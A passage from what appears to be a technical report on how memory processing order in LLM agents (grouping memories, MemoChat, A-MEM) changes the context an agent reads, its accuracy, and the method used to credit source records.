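| Keeps the last of each group (33 questions) | 87.5% | 21.0% | 88.1% | 28.0% |
| Keeps the three most recent (36 questions) | 94.0% | 26.9% | 91.7% | 16.7% |

The percentages are the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna. Restoring the record recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while adding an unrelated record did not, so the gain came from the record's content rather than from having an extra source. Three other proprietary models gave similar results. Qwen3-8B recovered only about 20 percentage points, and its gain with the grouping memory was not clearly different from zero. Xu and colleagues picked cases in which a supporting record had disappeared, so these figures show how much such a loss matters but not how often it happens.

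Neither processing order is better in general. Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 percentage points with the grouping memory, because the useful records tended to come early and that memory keeps records that arrive late. On a second dataset, with 38 to 62 conversation sessions per question, reversing the order lowered Luna's accuracy from 20.6% to 8.1% with a memory that keeps the last eight sessions processed.

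Reordering the sources can also change what the agent reads even when the memory keeps the same ones. MemoChat, a system that summarises conversations, kept the same sources for 62 of the 63 questions but produced a different context for every question. Xu and colleagues separated the effect of changing the order in which the summaries are built from the effect of changing the order in which the finished pieces are displayed. Changing the building order raised disagreement between answers by 5.9 percentage points above the noise floor, while changing the display order raised it by 1.3 points, which was not clearly different from zero. Reordering only the final context would have missed most of the effect. A third system, A-MEM, changed some of its internal labels, but the text that reached the model stayed identical.

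To credit records that pass through such a memory, the experimenter has to treat the processing order as the order in $v$ and rebuild the memory for each order. This can take less computation than the number of orders suggests if the memory follows a fixed rule and needs no language model. In the budgeting example, the four records can be processed in 24 orders, but the memory always ends up holding just one of them, so there are only four possible contexts. The experimenter can score each context once and weight it by six, the number of orders that lead to it.
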